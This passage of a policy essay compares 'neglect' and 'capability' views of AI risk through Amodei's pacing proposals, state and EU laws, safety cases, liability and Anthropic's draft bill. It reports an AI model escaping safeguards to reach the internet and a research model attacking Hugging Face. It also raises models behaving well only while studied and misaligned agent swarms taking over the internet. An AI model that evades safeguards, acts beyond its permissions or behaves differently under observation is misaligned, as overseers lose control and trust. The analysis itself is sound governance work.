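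Perplexity may still be a better measure than the amount of computing power spent on training, which existing laws mostly use. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, argues this on the grounds that much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. If efficiency doubled every year, then after a little over three years developers could train an equally able model with a tenth of the computing power, and a fixed computing threshold would no longer cover it.

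Pachocki did not specify an initial limit or a date, and The Vanguard USA found no reports of any other developer agreeing. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated pausing* by Alaga and Schuett, specified more of the procedure. A developer would pause certain work whenever its model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of this and pause related work, and all would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. This trigger covers only dangers that somebody tests for, but it does not depend on how companies count tokens.

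If the neglect view is right, a perplexity limit targets the wrong source of risk. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face differed from Sol in its training, not its scale. OpenAI has not published either model's perplexity score, but a limit that allowed Sol could well have allowed the research model too. The limit would not have helped staff notice the alerts they missed, and it could have stopped a more careful company from building a model it could control.

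### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei's proposals combine the two views more closely. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei argued that a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

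This prediction is an example of the capability view's argument, because the agents' ability increases while their tendencies stay the same. Amodei presents it as a worry and gives no calculation for the 6-to-12-month timeframe. He also refuses to treat the attack as one company's failure, and thinks every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them.

Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying those dangers in them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can teach researchers much more, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. By his reasoning, extra time helps only if models dangerous enough to learn from arrive before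 models too dangerous to study. That order of events is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, which is that small failures will come first.

The September essay proposes three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, to check whether the companies do what they claim. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Because laws take time, Amodei also wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

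On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess risks before releasing a frontier model, and also when they begin to train it or use it internally. They would publish serious incidents.
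- A government agency, or outsiders it licenses, would test and audit models. The authorities could stop the release, internal use or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would check the safety work independently.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the agency could extend the wait.
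- The authorities could stop a model that reached a given level of capability without safeguards to match.

The risk assessments and the evaluators mainly address neglect, while the waiting period and the power to stop models mainly address capability. Amodei leans towards neglect as the source of the danger. He writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...", and that good choices could make them very small. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

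In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for much stronger ones. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. The question is fair because someone can oppose a unilateral pause without opposing all pauses.

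However quickly AI does the research, a 90-day waiting period allows at most four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, and a 60-day period allows at most six. Neither limits how much each generation improves on the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). On these figures, he is right about any company that now produces fewer than four generations a year, because it could speed up and still comply with either wait.

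A 90-day wait could fail under either view. If the neglect view is right, a company that does not examine its models carefully in 30 days may not do so in 90 either. If the strong capability view is right, even a careful company could spend all 90 days studying a model that behaves well because somebody is studying it.

Embedded evaluators are similarly limited, because they can establish that a company follows its procedures but not that the procedures would work against a more capable model. Mowshowitz adds that companies, to protect commercial secrets, have not given evaluators the full access they promised. He also worries that a company could satisfy a duty to assess risk with a document written for the regulator, and points to the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for California. Having two documents makes it harder to know which one governs, although the California framework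 is not simply a weaker version of the company's own policy.

### Delays that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic took some steps before any law required them. It moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. Small-scale research continues, and Amodei says the delay will grow if the improvements are not good enough by January. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before using a frontier-advancing model in research on its successors, which would still allow up to 26 generations a year.

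Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. A company that waits voluntarily loses a good part of its lead, while a legal waiting period would at least apply to its competitors too.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough and which research is exempt from the 14-day rule as safety work. Its stock market prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches does believe that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The embedded evaluators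 could settle the matter if Anthropic let them publish the dates.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On the neglect view, acting before an incident is the better sign. Those who hold the capability view will care more about what the company can do in January that it could not do in November.

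Lotz also reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These would limit capability directly, but it is unclear how to measure the gap between AI and human intelligence.

### What existing laws regulate

Legislators can regulate how AI companies behave or limit what their models are able to do. Current laws mostly regulate company behavior, even when a property of the model determines which companies they cover.

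| Rule | Whom or what it covers | Main requirements | Does it limit capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and test results, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
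| EU rules for general-purpose models | Strictest for models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the weights | No fixed limit, but the European Commission can seek a model's withdrawal |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (a bill) | AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities | A permanent ban, and a pause in advanced development until federal rules exist | Yes |

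Wiblin says that California, New York and Illinois (with SB 315) have passed the country's flagship AI laws, and that a federal ban on state rules about published safety plans, independent evaluation and incident reports would undo most of them. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would also have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor brought the law close to California's.

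These state laws respond to the evidence for the neglect view. They would help outsiders notice a missing plan, a broken promise or a concealed incident. They would do little if a company wrote an honest plan and followed it, but its safeguards still failed. Even as a remedy for neglect, SB 53 is mild, since its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company worth a trillion dollars.

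The EU rules go further because the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. But it can only take a model off the European market. A company could still train or use the model elsewhere, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing.

The White House Accord has no legal force. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed it but argued that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. The capability view makes the same point about one careless holder, and it applies to any agreement that a company can leave. The Accord is less disappointing on the neglect view, since an auditor and a board committee could improve each company that keeps its commitments.

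The proposed ban, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the clearest legal expression of the capability view. If the neglect view is right, the ban would forbid systems that a careful company could have run safely, along with any benefits they would have brought. It would also leave careless companies free to mishandle weaker models after the temporary pause ended. The known break-ins did not require a superintelligent model. Someone would also have to decide when a model has surpassed human abilities, and models do so in different subjects at different times.

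### Why some would regulate companies

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating AI companies rather than individual models. A frontier developer makes many models, changes them constantly and uses some only in-house, so a law that attaches duties to each model above a computing threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A law that attaches duties to the developer covers its security, staff and unreleased work together.

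The events of 2026 support this, since OpenAI's failures involved a shared login, an unclear rule about when to stop a test and a reward that encouraged probing. None of these is a property of one finished model. The study of American reactors also found that plants run by the same company at the same site performed alike, which suggests that an inspector can learn a lot from examining the operator.

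Regulating only the large developers leaves out other sources of risk. A small company could build a dangerous model cheaply once methods improve, and a large one could publish a model that thousands of people then modify. The companies under supervision would then no longer determine the risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore defines pacing the frontier as influencing when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a specified level of capability.

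### Safety cases as a bridge

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. The company has to explain why its own precautions are enough, rather than follow a regulator's list.

AI researchers have sketched several kinds of safety case. In one, the developer argues that a model lacks the ability to cause a certain harm, such as a serious cyberattack, and supports this with tests of what the model can do. This argument no longer holds when a later model acquires the ability. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards would contain the model, which depends on monitoring, isolation and the people who run them. A developer that kept its safety case up to date would therefore have to show that it was careful when its models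 became capable enough to require care.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think most AI safety cases so far focus too much on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash when tested. A proper safety case would begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system.

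Feakins and colleagues also dispute a suggestion by Hilton and co-authors that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They reply that a more capable and opaque system probably needs a safer organisation around it. Both positions could be correct, because good culture may be necessary for running a powerful system, but an argument that rests mainly on culture would be far too weak to justify building one.

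The most important policy choice is who loses if a developer can't show that a model is safe. A rule that bars developers from training or using a model without an acceptable safety case works under either view, so legislators don't have to decide which is right. If care is enough to make a model safe, careful companies can proceed. If no company can make the case, however careful it is, the rule limits capability.

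That depends on reviewers who can recognise a bad case. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve what a company already meant to do. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, expect case-by-case regulation of AI to produce this, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. Companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If the neglect view is right, reviewers might also make the opposite mistake and reject a well-run system because nobody could prove it safe to a standard borrowed from reactors.

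### Negligence suits and suits to stop development

Plaintiffs could also ask courts for either kind of remedy. A state could sue a developer for running dangerous tests carelessly, and would try to prove that the company omitted a precaution a reasonable company would have taken. Campaigners could ask a court to forbid developers from building more capable systems, but they would have to persuade a judge that such systems would be dangerous whatever precautions the companies took.

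Evidence for a negligence suit is easier to find, because an unchecked internet connection or a dismissed alert leaves records, and competitors' practices help to show what was reasonable. But if the capability view is right, a negligence suit is of little use, since a company may take every reasonable precaution and still cause a disaster. Courts also award damages only after the harm has occurred.

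A successful lawsuit to stop AI development would take effect before any harm occurred. But the judge would have to rule on systems that nobody has built, and expert estimates of their risk differ by a factor of about thirty. If the neglect view is right, an order against every developer would also penalize careful developers for what others might do.

Amodei wants new rules to leave existing liability in place, so a company that complied with the rules would still be responsible for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. He also does not think liability alone would be enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

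### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Amodei's principles are much stronger than the draft federal law that Anthropic had circulated privately before he published them. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model only by proving to a single federal court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The government would have to explain specifically how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and the judge would not defer to the regulator. Wiblin is unsure whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would qualify.

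Such a standard suits a danger people already understand. It would be almost useless against the new abilities that worry Pachocki, who expects them but cannot say what they will be. An order would also expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again, and 45 days is shorter than the minimum waiting period Amodei now wants for every major new model.

The draft would also have barred states from requiring published safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Another clause listed the powers states would lose, including the power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill did not connect this clause to the part that removes state powers, but Wiblin sees no reason to include it other than to remove that power.

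The draft would therefore have failed under both views, because it weakened the state rules that expose careless companies and left federal officials with a power over dangerous models that they could hardly use. Wiblin does see one good reason to keep that power narrow, since some members of the Trump administration are openly hostile to Anthropic and might use a broader power to extract political concessions. He suggests letting state attorneys general petition the court as well, so that one official could not block a petition by refusing to file it.

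Anthropic has promised to revise the language on state laws. Amodei now writes that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the essay's proposals, points out that the draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported with its lobbying. He predicts the company will keep opposing strong laws, and proposes testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to support it publicly.

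### Whether regulation protects the leading companies

Bullock suspects Anthropic of wanting too little regulation, while other critics suspect it wants regulation to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with many lawyers will write the rules and then shut others out. He adds that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

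The Chinese complaint has a basis in the text. Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as well as Chinese access to data centres abroad. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) names three bills he supports for this purpose. He says these controls give American companies room to slow down. They would also protect those companies' lead, and they make it harder to ask China for the cooperation his September essay calls for.

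Domestically, the charge fits some policies better than others. Audits and reports cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% at a company with $100 million. The neglect view's remedies are therefore the most likely to burden small competitors, which is presumably why SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties.

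A limit on capability, by contrast, reduces the leaders' advantage. If every developer had to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.7, a company at 0.76 would soon have to wait while one at 0.85 caught up. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would also mainly affect the leader. Neither rule is an obvious choice for a company trying to protect its lead, although a permanent limit would help all the established companies if it kept newcomers from overtaking them with a better method.

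Letting followers catch up is also risky, because in Armstrong's model developers take fewer safety precautions when the race is closer. The limit would have to hold firmly enough that nobody had a reason to break it once the followers caught up.

A company's motives matter when deciding who should write the details of its proposal, though they do not determine whether the proposal would work. These details include the computing threshold, the list of exempt research and who decides when a milestone has been met. A developer that chose all three could comply with a strict-sounding law while changing very little.
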